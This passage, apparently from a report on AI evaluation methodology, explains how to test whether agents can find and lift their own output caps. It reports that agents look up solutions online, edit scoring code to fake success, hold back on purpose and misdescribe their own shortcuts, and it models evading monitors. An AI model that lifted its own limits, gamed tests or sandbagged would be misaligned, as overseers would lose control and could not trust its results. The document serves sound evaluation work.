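*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that how evaluators combine the results of several attempts affects what they measure. It asks them to choose a method that fits the ability being tested and to state which one they used.

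People who want to use an agent for work usually care about consistency. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that ran 14 models five times on each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. In an inability argument, however, even occasional success counts, because a developer could not say that an agent is unable to lift its own limits if it does so 30 percent of the time.

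Consistency matters for safety if failed attempts attract attention. Suppose each failure has a 20 percent chance of alerting somebody, and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught. An agent that succeeds on 30 percent of attempts would then have about a 68 percent chance of succeeding before anyone noticed (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20)), compared with about 21 percent for an agent that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts. Inconsistency therefore provides some protection, but how much depends on the monitoring, which the configuration tasks don't measure.

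The stricter standard is also more sensitive to faulty tests. If a bug ruins one run in ten, a perfect agent will pass 90 percent of its attempts but pass five in a row only 59 percent of the time. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks of an airline customer-service benchmark had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50 percent how often agents could succeed five times out of five.

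### Passes without self-knowledge

An agent can raise its output cap without understanding that the cap applies to it. For example, an agent that has no idea what is wrong might raise all twelve numbers in its configuration file, including the cap, and pass the test. An evaluator can detect this by checking which other entries changed, or by including entries that would break the task if the agent changed them.

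An agent may also remember the task. Google DeepMind released its evaluations as open source, which lets outsiders check them but also means later models may have seen the tasks in training. Agents with internet access can look up solutions during the test. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 had in one.

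ISED recommends keeping a large part of a test set private and comparing scores on the private and public parts. Changing the file path, setting name and cap would be an easy way to make a private version of a configuration task. If an agent passed the public task 95 percent of the time and the private one 30 percent of the time, much of the higher score would probably be due to familiarity with the public task, provided that the new names were as informative as the old ones.

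Other agents may pass because they treat the environment as a puzzle with a hidden trick, as Gemini sometimes does, or because they tamper with the scoring. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that edited the evaluation code to make it report success. The scoring program should therefore run somewhere the agent can't reach, especially in tasks that give the agent access to its own code.

Automatic checks for cheating may work badly on configuration tasks. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model breaks no explicit rule. But in these tasks the evaluator intends the agent to remove a restriction without being asked. A program that scans transcripts for tampering with the environment could easily flag every genuine pass, unless the evaluator specifies which edits are allowed.

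A pass is better evidence of self-knowledge if the agent diagnosed the problem before it opened the file. After two truncated reports, for example, it might write that its output seems to stop after about 200 tokens, and then search for a limit of that size. The evaluator should set a new random limit for each run.

An evaluator could also make the agent choose between two possible causes. Suppose the agent and a separate document program each have a length limit, and a coin toss decides which limit is low enough to cut off the report. The agent can find out by checking whether its own messages are cut off too. If it edits the right file first in at least 18 of 20 runs, guessing is a poor explanation, because an agent that guessed would do that well in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20 runs.

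The agent's own account of how it passed is weaker evidence. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about shortcuts they had taken in cybersecurity tests, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. An evaluator should check an agent's stated reasons against the log of what it did.

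### What different patterns support

The table gives the strongest conclusion each pattern would support, assuming enough attempts and a working test. Each conclusion applies only to the setup the evaluator used.

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Almost always passes, including private versions with random caps, and changes only the relevant setting | The agent can discover this kind of limit on itself and remove it |
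| Almost always passes the public version but often fails private ones | The agent can lift the limit in a familiar task, and may not be able to work out an unfamiliar one |
| Passes a few times in 50 | The agent is sometimes able to do the task, so a claim of inability is false |
| Never passes in 50, with no other tests | Its pass rate is probably below 6 percent, for unknown reasons |
| Fails with its own setting and a neutral one, but passes both when given the location | Poor searching explains most of the failures |
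| Passes with a neutral setting but fails with its own, even when given the location | The difficulty is specific to its own settings, and may be poor self-knowledge or reluctance |
| Fails until a general policy permits it to edit settings | The agent was able to make the change and was probably holding back |
| Describes its limit when asked but does not act on it | The agent can infer the limit when prompted, so its failure does not show that it lacks that ability |
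| Almost always passes some configuration tasks and often fails others | The agent has the basic abilities, and something about the harder tasks defeats it |

Two of these patterns come from the two-by-two design, and a single pass rate could not reveal either of them.

A model that describes its limit but doesn't act on it is probably the easiest to misjudge. Suppose an agent lifts its cap in 2 of 50 runs, but correctly explains the cap in 45 when the evaluator asks why its reports are incomplete. The pass rate alone would suggest that the agent knows almost nothing about its situation, while its answers would suggest that it knows a lot. The agent may not think about limits until someone raises the subject, or it may think about them and be unable or unwilling to change the file.

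This result should concern a safety team because an ordinary user who complains that a report is incomplete could prompt the same diagnosis, leaving the agent one or two steps from lifting the cap. The agent's low pass rate is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in any deployment where people comment on its work.

### How to word a claim

"Model X lacks situational awareness" is too broad for any of these results. A more careful claim, with invented details, might read:

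> In December 2026, version 2.1 of Model X did not lift its own output cap in any of 50 attempts at Max Tokens. It ran at high reasoning effort in a scaffold with a command line, a file editor, no memory and a limit of 40 steps, and the prompt gave no hints about its settings. Its pass rate under these conditions is probably below 6 percent. It lifted a similar cap on a document program in 41 of 50 attempts, so poor searching is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures. The test did not distinguish poor self-knowledge from reluctance. The developer should repeat the test if the model changes, the scaffold gains a memory or new tools, or the agent's instructions start to describe its settings or permit it to edit them.

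This is much longer than the broad claim, but a reader can tell from it whether the result applies to a particular product. For instance, someone who plans to give the model a memory will know to ask for another test.

Evaluators have no finished standard for reporting tests of this kind. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science formally excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, though the network says many of its practices also apply to agents. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance that covers agent systems, with comments open until the end of March.

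The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, provider, code version and settings. ISED also asks for the purpose of the test, its limitations and any conflict of interest. The last is relevant whenever a developer grades its own model. NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour and encourages evaluators to say how they reviewed their transcripts.

The Network advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total. This would be hard to do with Google DeepMind's suite, because it has eleven tasks and only two or three would be left for the final result. To follow the advice, a developer would need to write many more tasks, which would also narrow the wide uncertainty about unfamiliar settings.

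In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues ask developers whose safety cases depend on test results to explain in more detail how they chose the pass threshold, what they did to prevent sandbagging, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Explaining what would overturn the conclusion is especially useful for a low score, because the developer must then say which missing ability the argument depends on.

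### When to test again

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. It suggests treating results as valid for a limited time and setting a reassessment date based on how fast techniques are improving.

Retesting on a fixed date is sensible, but the cause of the failures can be a better guide to when to retest. In the example with the 14 percent pass rate, raising the agent's search success from 30 to 90 percent would raise the pass rate to about 41 percent with no change in self-knowledge or willingness. A developer that relied on the original pass rate should therefore keep checking how well the agent finds neutral configuration files, which takes little effort, and repeat the full test when the agent gets better at finding them. If the agent fails because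 it is reluctant, better searching matters less, and the developer should retest when it changes the agent's instructions or permissions.

A pass can also go out of date, but a newer version's failure shouldn't automatically cancel it. If version 2.1 of a model lifts its own cap and version 2.2 does not, version 2.2 may only be more reluctant to do so. Until the developer has tested version 2.2 with explicit permission to edit its settings, the developer should assume that version 2.2 can still lift the cap.
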